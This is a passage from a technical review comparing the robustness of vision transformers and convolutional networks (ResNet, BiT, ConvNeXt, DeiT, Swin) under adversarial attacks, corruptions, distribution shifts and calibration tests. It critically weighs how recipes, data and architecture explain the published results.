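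Under adversarial attacks that could change each colour value by at most one step out of 255, however, ViTs trained only on ImageNet were more robust than ResNets of equivalent size. The two families also had different weaknesses. Pixel changes designed to fool a ViT-B/16 lowered a ResNet-101's accuracy by only 2.5 points, and changes designed to fool the ResNet-101 lowered the ViT's accuracy by 0.4 points.

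Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, made a stronger claim for the transformer. They compared ViT with BiT, Google's family of scaled-up ResNets, after pretraining both on ImageNet-21k. ViT-L/16, with 305 million parameters, had 85.15% clean accuracy and an mCE of 45.5. The closest BiT, with 388 million parameters, had 84.7% clean accuracy and an mCE of 58.3. The paper reports that the ViT was 4.3 times as accurate as this BiT on ImageNet-A, but the scores in its appendix work out to 28.1% and 10.4%, a ratio of 2.7. The 4.3 ratio fits a comparison with a BiT that has only 45 million parameters.

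The ViTs did not score higher on every test. On images with severely altered contrast, ViT-B/16 scored 12.9%, while a BiT with less than a third of its parameters scored 16.9%. When objects appeared on backgrounds from random classes, ViT-L/16 was more accurate than the BiT, at 81.7% against 76.6%. But the ViT's accuracy was 6.8 points lower than on backgrounds from the correct class, while the BiT's was only 4.6 points lower.

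Paul and Chen credit both pretraining and attention. Their evidence for pretraining is strong. Switching a ViT-B/16 from ImageNet to ImageNet-21k pretraining raised its accuracy from 8.6% to 21.7% on ImageNet-A and from 28.2% to 41.8% on ImageNet-R. For attention, they show that most convolutional networks with some added form of attention beat an ordinary ResNet-50 on these test sets, but they acknowledge that these networks were trained differently from the ViT in the same comparison.

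They also blanked out random squares of the images. With half of each image masked, ViT-L/16's accuracy fell from 83% to 60.4% and the BiT's fell from 79% to 52%, which they took as a further sign that attention helps. But the ViT started higher and was trained differently, so attention is only one possible cause of its smaller drop.

Bai and colleagues' objection to mismatched model sizes and data applies only partly to the study by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, which used ResNets with 23 to 965 million parameters and the same pretraining sets for ResNets and ViTs. The objection to mismatched training recipes is harder to answer. ViT's original recipe uses the Adam optimizer and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, while BiT's uses the SGD optimizer and no dropout. Paul and Chen mention these differences but do not test whether they affect robustness.

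### Adversarial attacks on the matched pair

To remove these differences, Bai and colleagues trained both models themselves on ImageNet alone. They cut DeiT's usual 300 epochs to 100, the standard length for a ResNet. At first each model kept its own recipe. ResNet-50 used SGD with almost no regularization, while DeiT-S used AdamW with Mixup, CutMix and RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen edits to each image. The 76.9% and 76.8% come from this setup, in which the models match in size, data, training length and clean accuracy, but not in recipe.

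DeiT-S looked slightly more robust under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks. When each colour value could change by at most about 0.25/255, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At the common limit of 4/255, both fell to 0%.

Comparing the models at a perturbation size of 4/255 requires adversarial training. Bai and colleagues altered the training images with a single-step attack, which needs little compute. This worked for ResNet-50 but failed for DeiT-S, which reached only about 4% accuracy under a weak attack, because altered pixels combined with heavy augmentation made the images too hard to learn from. Gradually strengthening the augmentation over the first ten epochs raised DeiT-S's accuracy to about 44%.

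DeiT-S then led ResNet-50 by nine points under AutoAttack, until Bai and colleagues changed the ResNet's activation function. This is the simple function that a network applies to each number between its layers. ResNets normally use ReLU and transformers use GELU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x),\qquad \mathrm{GELU}(x)=x\,\Phi(x),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while the slope of GELU changes smoothly. Adversarial training uses slopes to find harmful pixel changes, and earlier research had found that ReLU's jump weakens it. In the table, PGD-100 is an attack that improves its pixel changes over 100 steps.

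| Adversarially trained model | Activation | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-100 (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

With GELU, ResNet-50 matched DeiT-S to within a tenth of a point under both attacks. Attention is therefore unnecessary for this level of adversarial robustness, at least for models of this size and at this perturbation limit.

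The change that helped the ResNet was to its activation function, which is part of the architecture, although Bai and colleagues describe the result as a ResNet adopting the transformer's training recipe. When they tried other parts of that recipe on the ResNet, AdamW made adversarial training collapse and heavy augmentation made it unstable. DeiT-S also did badly with the ResNet's recipe, falling to 59.9% clean accuracy and 31.9% under PGD-100. Training two architectures with the same recipe is therefore not necessarily a fair comparison, because the recipe may suit one much better than the other.

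### How augmentation changes the gap

An attacker can also cover part of an image instead of slightly changing all of it. The Texture Patch Attack places four textured patches on an image, covering at most 10% of it. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy under this attack and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. Bai and colleagues suspected that augmentation explained the gap, because CutMix trains a model on images with pieces of other images pasted in. Adding CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 49.1%, and adding CutMix with RandAugment raised it to 52.4%.

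DeiT-S was trained with all three augmentations. In the closest comparison, ResNet-50 used the same three and scored 48.6%, almost the same as DeiT-S. With ten patches instead of four, the best ResNet-50 scored 34.5%, 5.6 points above DeiT-S.

The same changes helped much less with distribution shifts. The table gives results for different versions of ResNet-50. The ImageNet-C column again appears to be a plain average error, so lower is better.

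| Model and augmentation | Clean (%) | Texture patches (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 76.9 | 19.7 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment and Mixup | 75.7 | 31.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7 | 52.4 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 7.1 |
| ResNet-50, Mixup and CutMix | 77.1 | 39.8 | 6.1 | 55.1 | 8.8 |
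| ResNet-50, all three | 76.4 | 48.6 | 5.5 | 54.0 | 9.1 |
| ResNet-50, full DeiT-S recipe | 76.3 | not reported | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| DeiT-S, all three | 76.8 | 47.7 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

None of these augmentation combinations made ResNet-50 most robust on every test. RandAugment with CutMix protected best against patches but gave the lowest accuracy on stylized images, below even ResNet-50 with no augmentation. RandAugment with Mixup worked best on corrupted and stylized images, though it lowered clean accuracy by about a point.

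DeiT-S outperformed every version of ResNet-50 on all three shifted test sets. Bai and colleagues conclude that the training recipe had only subtle effects and that the architecture explains the gap. But their results suggest a larger role for the recipe. The best recipe closed 5.6 of the 9.9 points between the models on ImageNet-C and 2.5 of the 4.7 points on Stylized-ImageNet. It closed only 3.1 of 9.0 points on ImageNet-A, but that dataset was filtered using ResNet-50s, which puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. Experiments with many more versions of ResNet-50 are needed to determine how much recipes can change its robustness.

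Longer training did not remove the robustness gap either. After 300 epochs, DeiT-S reached 79.9% clean accuracy and ResNet-50 only 78.1%, so Bai and colleagues compared DeiT-S with the larger ResNet-101, which reached 80.2%. DeiT-S has half as many parameters as ResNet-101, but its error was still 3.0 points lower on ImageNet-C and its accuracy 3.2 points higher on Stylized-ImageNet. Its lead on ImageNet-A was only 1.6 points.

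### The case for attention

Two further experiments led Bai and colleagues to credit "self-attention-like architectures" for DeiT-S's greater robustness. In one, which used distillation, ImageNet-C error depended more on the student's architecture than on the teacher's. A ResNet-50 trained to reproduce DeiT-S's class probabilities reached 76.7% clean accuracy, but its ImageNet-C error was still 54.2%, only 1.4 points below that of a ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe and no teacher. A DeiT-S that learned from a ResNet-50 had an error of 49.3%, much closer to that of an ordinary DeiT-S than to that of a ResNet-50.

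The other experiment tested a hybrid model of about 21 million parameters, in which the output of a ResNet-18's convolutional blocks feeds into a small DeiT. Trained with the DeiT recipe, the hybrid beat a ResNet-50 trained the same way by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet, but did worse than the pure transformer.

The hybrid provides only limited evidence that attention improves robustness. Its scores rose to about 5.6% on ImageNet-A and 10.7% on Stylized-ImageNet, but the ResNet-50 trained with RandAugment and Mixup scored 6.3% and 10.8% without any transformer blocks. A transformer block also differs from a ResNet block in ways other than attention, such as having fewer activation and normalization layers and using GELU. The experiments support the idea that something in DeiT-S's architecture helps, but they cannot identify attention as the cause.

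### Building a more robust ResNet without attention

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, separated some of these differences. The team shares two members with the earlier study but reached the opposite conclusion. They trained all their main models with the standard 300-epoch DeiT recipe and kept computation close to DeiT-S's, about 4.6 billion operations per image.

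They began by modernizing the ResNet with depth-wise convolutions, which need much less computation because they apply each filter to only one channel in a layer. They used the computation this saved to widen the network. The simplest of their four designs, ResNet-DW, almost matched DeiT-S on clean images (79.7% accuracy against 79.8%) but was much weaker on corrupted ones, with an error of 50.1% against 42.8%.

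The first change was to the start of the network. A standard ResNet begins with overlapping filters and a pooling step, which together shrink the image grid to a quarter of its width and height. Wang and colleagues replaced them with separate square patches, as in a ViT, and added blocks later in the network to keep the computation constant.

| Start of ResNet-DW | Clean (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
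|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.7 | 10.6 | 50.1 | 41.3 | 29.1 |
| 4-pixel patches | 79.6 | 11.4 | 51.2 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| 8-pixel patches | 79.9 | 12.7 | 47.6 | 42.5 | 30.1 |
| 16-pixel patches | 78.5 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 32.0 |

With 16-pixel patches, ResNet-DW lost 1.2 points of clean accuracy but gained 6.4 points on stylized images, and its error on corrupted images fell by 5.8 points. Someone choosing between these versions by clean accuracy would reject the one that did best on all four shifted sets. The trade-off is not inevitable, since 8-pixel patches improved ResNet-DW's shifted scores and also raised its clean accuracy, though only by 0.2 points. In the other three designs, 8-pixel patches improved every shifted score and changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.2 points.

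Wang and colleagues also tried shrinking the image with four small overlapping convolutions instead of patches. On ResNet-DW, this kept clean accuracy at 79.6% and raised Stylized-ImageNet accuracy to 16.2%, nearly as high as with 16-pixel patches. But the ImageNet-C error was 48.4%, compared with 44.3% with patches, and the other three designs showed the same pattern. This suggests that shrinking the image early is enough to improve accuracy on changed textures, while resistance to corruption depends more on the patches.

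In tests by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, ViTs with 32-pixel patches did worse than those with 16-pixel patches on clean images, corruptions and renditions, and were easier to fool with rotations and shifts. They did rely more on shape when an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. These findings do not directly conflict with Wang and colleagues' result on larger patches, because larger patches also reduce a ViT's computation, and Wang and colleagues added blocks to avoid that reduction.

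Wang and colleagues next enlarged the 3-by-3 filters to as much as 13 by 13, imitating attention's reach across the whole image. Larger filters generally improved both clean accuracy and robustness, with little further gain at the largest sizes. Because the convolutions were depth-wise, larger filters added little computation. Going from 3 to 13 pixels usually added about 0.3 billion operations, while going from 3 to 5 pixels in an ordinary ResNet-50 would add more than 3 billion.

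Finally, they removed normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, and activation layers. A ResNet block has three of each, and a transformer block has fewer. Keeping only one of each improved one of the other designs, ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW, from 79.7% to 80.5% on clean images and from 42.9% to 47.2% on ImageNet-R, and cut its ImageNet-C error from 47.9% to 45.0%. But keeping the wrong activation layer in this design lowered its clean accuracy to below 69%.

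### The final Robust-ResNets

The combined models, which Wang and colleagues call Robust-ResNets, use 16-pixel patches, filters of 7 or 11 pixels, and one activation and one normalization layer per block. The four versions differ mainly in block layout.

| Model | Clean (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
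| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 27.7 | 7.0 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 | 19.9 |
| Robust-ResNet-DW | 79.4 | 18.6 | 42.3 | 45.9 | 33.0 | 12.3 |
| Robust-ResNet-Inverted-DW | 79.0 | 19.5 | 42.1 | 45.9 | 32.8 | 11.8 |
| Robust-ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | 79.2 | 20.2 | 40.9 | 48.7 | 35.2 | 12.5 |
| Robust-ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW | 79.9 | 19.3 | 41.6 | 46.0 | 32.8 | 14.0 |

All four Robust-ResNet models beat DeiT-S on stylized images, corruptions, renditions and sketches, although three have lower clean accuracy. They lead by at least 3.7 points on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, far more than the variation of up to 0.3 points between training runs with different random seeds. The lead on ImageNet-C is less certain, because Robust-ResNet-DW is ahead by only 0.5 points and its error varied by about 0.6 points between runs.

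The claim that Robust-ResNets match transformers holds for four of the five shifted sets. The exception is ImageNet-A, where DeiT-S leads by 5.9 to 8.1 points. Its lead shrank to between 1.3 and 4.6 points with images of 320 pixels instead of 224, and Wang and colleagues conjecture that the objects in ImageNet-A are smaller than usual. The dataset's ResNet-based filtering may also contribute. Neither explanation was tested directly here.

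The patches account for much of the difference from ordinary modernized ResNets. Without them, a ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW with large filters and fewer layers reached 81.4% clean accuracy, 2.2 points higher than the final version. Its ImageNet-C error was 42.9%, almost the same as DeiT-S's, and it scored 48.3% on ImageNet-R. But it was also 1.6 points more accurate than DeiT-S on clean images, so the baseline trend may explain some of its accuracy under shift. The version with patches scored higher on all four shifted sets despite its lower clean accuracy, which is better evidence of added effective robustness.

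At four times the computation, three of the four designs beat the larger DeiT-B on the same four test sets. The best had an ImageNet-C error of 35.1%, compared with 37.9% for DeiT-B, at nearly equal clean accuracy (81.9% and 81.8%). These larger ResNets used ConvNeXt's training recipe instead of DeiT's, so their results show that the designs scale up but isolate the effect of architecture less well than the smaller models' results do.

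Wang and colleagues also repeated the distillation test with DeiT-S as the teacher. The Robust-ResNet students outperformed DeiT-S under distribution shift, while the modernized ResNets without the three changes still did worse than their teacher. The Robust-ResNets did about as well with no teacher, so this result does not show that robustness passed from teacher to student.

### A recipe-matched test that still favours the ViT

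Another study from the same year found that the transformer kept its lead. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S of similar size with the same DeiT recipe. They then improved the ResNet further with squeeze-and-excite and strided convolution. Squeeze-and-excite, a form of attention over channels, averages each channel across the whole image and uses the results to strengthen some channels and weaken others. Strided convolution replaces average pooling to shrink the image grid. The table shows the changes added one at a time, with the retained share calculated from the two accuracies. The mCE here is the standard version, on a different scale from the ImageNet-C errors above.

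| Model | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | Share retained (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 38.8 | 51 | 76.7 |
| with DeiT recipe | 79.0 | 43.9 | 56 | 69.7 |
| and squeeze-and-excite | 79.8 | 50.1 | 63 | 63.1 |
| and strided convolution | 80.2 | 52.1 | 65 | 61.6 |
| ViT-S | 79.9 | 58.0 | 73 | 56.2 |

DeiT-S was 5.9 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on corrupted images, but slightly less accurate on clean ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that its robustness advantage may come from its self-attention architecture.

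In the third row, squeeze-and-excite added 6.2 points under corruption and only 0.8 on clean images. This looks like good evidence that even a simple kind of attention helps, but part of the gain may come from a weak starting model. Its 43.9% is low for a ResNet-50 with the DeiT recipe. Bai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues reported errors for such models after 300 epochs that correspond to accuracies of about 49% to 50%.

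Zhou and colleagues also offer a theory of why attention would help. It uses the information bottleneck, the idea that a good representation discards irrelevant details of its input and keeps what matters. If X is a noisy input, X′ the clean signal behind it and Z the model's representation, the aim is to minimize

$$I(X,Z)-I(Z,X'),$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, one step towards this goal has the same form as an attention layer. Attention would then group similar patches together and average away some of the noise. In their measurements, random noise faded more as it passed through a ViT-S than through a ResNet-50, and the patches formed clearer groups in the same layers.

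The proof shows that attention can filter noise, but it doesn't rule out that large filters can too. The noise measurements compare two networks that also differ in their patches and normalization, so, like the hybrid experiment, they don't isolate the effect of attention.

### Why the conclusions differ

The studies controlled different things, and the last column shows which model made fewer errors on corrupted images.

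| Study | Training data | Recipe | Size | Better on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | Same three pretraining sets | Each family's own | Wide range in both families | ViT after JFT, ResNet after ImageNet alone |
| Paul and Chen | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | Each family's own | 305M (ViT) and 388M (BiT) | ViT |
| Bai and colleagues | ImageNet | Own and shared recipes | 22M and 25M | DeiT-S |
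| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet | Same DeiT recipe | Similar computation | Redesigned ResNets |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | Same DeiT recipe | 22M and 25M | ViT-S |

Among models trained only on ImageNet, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found ViTs less robust to corruption than ResNets, while Bai and colleagues found DeiT-S more robust than ResNet-50. DeiT's heavy augmentation is a likely reason for the difference, because a ViT without strong regularization overfits a dataset of ImageNet's size. The transformer's result therefore depends on the training recipe, but ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe was still less robust.

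Wang et al. and Zhou et al. disagree mostly about which convolutional network to compare with the transformer. Their measurements agree well. The best ResNet-50 in the squeeze-and-excite experiment had an average error of 47.9% on ImageNet-C. The other team's modernized ResNets had similar errors, 47.7% to 50.1%, before that team improved them further with patches, larger filters and fewer layers. The transformers had errors of 42.0% and 42.8%.

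The Robust-ResNets reached the transformer's level of robustness to corruptions, sketches and renditions without attention, which suggests that attention isn't required. It isn't sufficient either. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Swin-T had higher clean accuracy than DeiT-S (81.3% against 79.9%) but scored lower on ImageNet-C (55.4% against 58.1%). They attribute this to Swin's small attention windows, which may contain nothing useful to attend to. Swin's patch size could also contribute, since it starts with 4-pixel patches, which did little for corruption robustness in the modernized ResNets.

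Attention could still be one of several ways to gain robustness. Bhojanapalli and colleagues limited attention in trained ViTs to nearby patches and found that accuracy declined only gradually, but they measured this on clean images. None of the five studies included a more direct test, which would replace the attention layers in DeiT-S with large filters, keep its patches, activations and training recipe, and measure accuracy on the shifted sets.

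## Modern convolutional networks against transformers after pretraining

Robust-ResNets matched DeiT-S on most shifted test sets, but these are all fairly small models trained only on ImageNet. Among larger models with more pretraining data, the best convolutional networks also keep up with transformers on natural shifts. The best family varies across tests of confidence and tests on unfamiliar images. Two copies of the same transformer trained with different recipes can differ more in their results than a ConvNeXt and a transformer do.

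### Thirteen models pretrained on ImageNet-21k

*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) compared six BiTs, three ConvNeXts, two ViTs and two Swins, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The team downloaded the models and deliberately did not match their training recipes. They thought Bai and colleagues had weakened DeiT by cutting back its training, which made the results less useful for choosing the best available model. Keeping the standard recipes avoids that problem, but a gap between two families may then come from their training.

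| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152x4 | 936 | 78.2 | 67.1 | 47.6 | 35.1 | 30.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 85.5 | 75.4 | 62.5 | 48.6 | 52.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 196 | 86.3 | 76.8 | 64.6 | 50.1 | 58.2 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 348 | 86.6 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 52.7 | 61.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 78.0 | 66.3 | 43.2 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
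| ViT-L/16 | 304 | 84.4 | 74.3 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 47.1 |
| Swin-B | 87 | 84.7 | 74.7 | 59.6 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Swin-L | 195 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 64.2 | 48.9 | 59.5 |

ConvNeXt-XL came first on all four shifted sets. It also had the highest clean accuracy, so the baseline trend would predict some of that lead. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are a fairer comparison because they are almost the same size and their clean accuracies are within half a point. ConvNeXt-L was ahead by 0.1 points on ImageNetV2, 0.3 on ImageNet-R and 1.2 on ImageNet-Sketch, while Swin-L was ahead by 1.3 on ImageNet-A. These differences are too small and mixed to favour either family.

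The low BiT scores are partly due to image preprocessing. For the main results, Pinto and colleagues resized every image to 256 by 256 pixels and kept the central 224 by 224. They repeated the tests with the preprocessing that the model library recommends for each network. The ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin scores hardly changed, but BiT-R152x4 rose from 78.2% to 84.5% on clean images and from 30.8% to 58.5% on ImageNet-A.

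With that preprocessing, BiT-R152x4 has almost the same clean accuracy as ViT-L/16 (84.5% against 84.3%), though it has three times as many parameters. The BiT was 12.2 points ahead on ImageNet-A, the ViT was 7.7 points ahead on ImageNet-R and 5.0 on ImageNet-Sketch, and they were level on ImageNetV2. The BiT's lead on ImageNet-A is odd because BiT is a ResNet and the dataset's makers filtered it with ResNets. A smaller BiT, with 387 million parameters, scored 27.1% on ImageNet-A under one kind of preprocessing and 53.1% under the other. Paul and Chen reported 10.4% for a BiT of about that size. ImageNet-A scores for ResNets from different papers are therefore a poor basis for comparing families.

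Larger images raise accuracy on ImageNet-A for the other families too. ViT-L/16 scored 46.4% on ImageNet-A when fine-tuned on 224-pixel images and 63.1% when fine-tuned on 384-pixel images, but its ImageNet-R score rose by only 1.5 points. ConvNeXt-XL gained 8.5 points on ImageNet-A and 1.2 on ImageNet-R. These results fit Wang and colleagues' conjecture that objects in ImageNet-A are unusually small.

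The transformer might also have benefited more from pretraining, since ViTs need more data than convolutional networks to reach their best clean accuracy. One pair of models, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B, can be used to check this because both also have versions trained on ImageNet alone.

| Points gained from ImageNet-21k pretraining | Clean | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
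| ConvNeXt-B | 1.8 | 1.7 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 16.8 |
| Swin-B | 1.7 | 3.0 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 15.5 |

Pretraining helped Swin-B slightly more than ConvNeXt-B on three of the four shifted sets, but ConvNeXt-B was more accurate on all four both before and after pretraining. Both models improved far more on images with changes of style than on clean images. A ViT could behave differently because it has less locality built in than Swin.

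### Confidence and unfamiliar images

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its first choice. The classifier is calibrated if confidence matches accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts n predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins:

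$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_i)-\mathrm{conf}(B_i)\big| ,$$

where |B_i| is the number of predictions in bin i. If a model is 80% confident about each of 100 images and gets 70 right, its error is 10 points. The table gives the ECE of the largest model in each family, where lower is better.

| Model | Clean | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
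|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152x4 | 9.4 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 31.5 | 29.9 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 11.2 | 7.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 10.7 | 12.0 |
| Swin-L | 5.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 8.7 | 6.2 |

ViT-L/16 was the best calibrated of these models on clean images. Swin-L was worse calibrated than both ViT-L/16 and ConvNeXt-XL on clean images but better than either on every shifted set. This may be because expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If Swin-L is underconfident on clean images, a fall in accuracy under shift could bring its accuracy closer to its confidence and lower its ECE. Pinto and colleagues did not test this explanation. ViT-L/16 and Swin-L are both transformers, but their results differ so much that attention is unlikely to explain either one.

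Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 70 of 100 test cases are negative and a classifier calls every case negative with 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 30 mistakes. The prediction rejection ratio measures how well confidence identifies mistakes. It is 100% if the model is least confident about exactly the images it gets wrong, 0% if confidence is no better than chance, and negative if the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

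On ImageNetV2, ViT-L/16 had a ratio of 72.4%, ConvNeXt-XL 70.1% and Swin-L 68.5%. On ImageNet-R, Swin-L had the only positive ratio of the thirteen models, at 36.5%. This result is unreliable, because using the recommended preprocessing changed the ratio to −25.4% but changed Swin-L's accuracy by only 0.2 points. The ratios on ImageNet-A were similarly unstable.

The out-of-distribution detection test mixed 10,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures with 2,000 from ImageNet-O, whose pictures belong to none of ImageNet's classes. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a model is more uncertain about a random ImageNet-O picture than about a random ordinary one, so chance is 50%. ViT-L/16 reached 90.6%, ConvNeXt-XL 90.0%, Swin-L 87.8% and BiT-R152x4 80.1%. The order changed at the smaller size, with ConvNeXt-B at 85.7%, Swin-B at 83.7% and ViT-B/16 at 79.9%.

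Earlier papers reported a dramatic advantage for transformers on this task. Pinto and colleagues attribute much of it to the use of the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on which kind of picture counts as the target and how common that kind is. The smallest BiT scored 23.3% and ViT-L/16 scored 64.6% with unfamiliar pictures as the target, but they scored 90.2% and 97.9% with ordinary pictures as the target. AUROC is the same for either target, at 65.2% for the BiT and 90.6% for ViT-L/16. The small BiT is therefore worse, but neither pair of precision-recall scores gives a fair idea of how much worse.

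### Why no family won throughout

Pinto and colleagues tested a common argument for transformers, that attention helps a model avoid misleading local cues by connecting distant parts of an image. They used images that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In training, the digit and the photograph each predicted the label perfectly. When the team then randomized the digit, the accuracy of twelve of the thirteen models fell to between 48% and 49%, about what guessing would give. When they randomized the photograph instead, those twelve stayed above 99%. Both families had learned the digit, the simpler cue, and ignored the photograph. ViT-L/16 was a slight exception, scoring 52.8% with the digit randomized and 95.7% with the photograph randomized.

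The families differed on more realistic cues. In a test of reliance on backgrounds, moving objects from backgrounds of the correct class to backgrounds of a random class lowered accuracy by 2.9 points for ConvNeXt-XL, 4.0 for ViT-L/16 and 4.5 for Swin-L. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, ViT-L/16 identified the shape 47.2% of the time, ConvNeXt-XL 37.0% and Swin-L 30.1%. Attention therefore doesn't prevent a model from relying on texture, and a convolutional network can depend less on backgrounds than a transformer does.

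The family names also cover many design choices, such as patch size, attention range, filter size and normalization. These choices, the training recipes and the differences in clean accuracy could plausibly affect each test differently, so there is little reason to expect one family to do best on every test.

### ConvNeXt-B and DeiT3-B at equal clean accuracy

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compares ConvNeXt-B with DeiT3-B, a ViT-B/16 trained with an improved recipe, at equal clean accuracy. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet, and both reach 85.5%. They have 89 and 87 million parameters, respectively. The ViT-B/16 that Pinto and colleagues tested has the same basic architecture and pretraining set as DeiT3-B but only 78.0% clean accuracy. ConvNeXt-B's large lead over it therefore mostly reflects how that particular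 ViT was trained.

A second pair of models uses the same two architectures but is trained with CLIP on LAION-400M, which contains 400 million captioned web images. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 66.3% for ConvNeXt-B and 67.0% for ViT-B/16. A difference between the architectures that appears in both pairs probably comes from the architecture itself. Differences between the pairs come from the supervision or the data, because the labelled and captioned images are from different collections.

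| Measure | ConvNeXt-B, supervised | DeiT3-B, supervised | ConvNeXt-B, CLIP | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 85.5 | 85.5 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Accuracy on synthetic scenes (%) | 32.2 | 29.4 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Accuracy at half resolution (%) | 78.1 | 69.5 | 51.5 | 39.1 |
| Accuracy at three times the zoom (%) | 68.5 | 54.8 | 33.3 | 36.1 |
| ECE on clean images (points) | 2.5 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
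| ECE on ImageNet-R (points) | 2.8 | 4.1 | 14.1 | 13.3 |
| Decisions that follow shape over texture (%) | 33.3 | 39.8 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet-X error ratio | 1.43 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.19 |

On seven variants of ImageNet, including ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C, the convolutional network and the transformer had similar average accuracy when trained the same way, whether supervised or with CLIP. The supervised models beat the CLIP models on all of these sets except ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Vishniakov and colleagues still list robustness among the advantages of supervised ConvNeXt in their conclusion. Their tests of resolution and zoom support that claim better than the ImageNet variants do.

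ConvNeXt was fairly consistently more accurate than ViT on PUG-ImageNet, a set of synthetic scenes that vary each object's pose, size and texture, and on images at half the usual resolution. On PUG-ImageNet, it led in six of seven pairs of different sizes, and in the seventh the ViT had nearly twice as many parameters. At half resolution, it led in all seven. Results for zoom were more mixed, with ConvNeXt ahead in all the supervised pairs and the two larger CLIP pairs but 2.8 points behind in the base-size CLIP pair. On images much larger than usual (640 pixels), the CLIP ViTs were more accurate than the CLIP ConvNeXts at every model size.

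The differences between models on ImageNet-X follow the type of supervision. This dataset records why each picture is unusual, for example because something blocks the object or its texture is strange. The error ratio divides a model's error on such pictures by its error on all of ImageNet. CLIP has lower ratios than the supervised models, which means its mistakes are spread more evenly over easy and difficult pictures. However, its overall error is more than twice as high, and it still makes more mistakes on the difficult pictures. Multiplying the ratio by overall error gives an average error on those pictures of about 41% for the CLIP ConvNeXt and 21% for the supervised one.

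Shape preference depends on supervision, size and architecture together. The supervised transformers followed shape more often than ConvNeXts of the same size class. For the CLIP models, the gap was half a percentage point at base size, and at the largest size ConvNeXt followed shape more often than the transformer (67.0% versus 58.5%).

Calibration is the clearest case where the training recipe determines which family ranks higher. Vishniakov and colleagues found ConvNeXt-B better calibrated than DeiT3-B, and they attribute the conflict with older research to its use of older convolutional networks. But Pinto and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt-B and got the opposite order on clean images, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.4 for ViT-B/16 and 2.9 for ConvNeXt-B. ConvNeXt-B's error is similar in both studies. The transformers were trained differently, which moved their error from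 well below ConvNeXt-B's in Pinto's study to well above it in Vishniakov's. Among CLIP models, the ViT was also better calibrated at base size, but the two larger ConvNeXts were better calibrated than their ViT counterparts.

### Shifts that increase gradually

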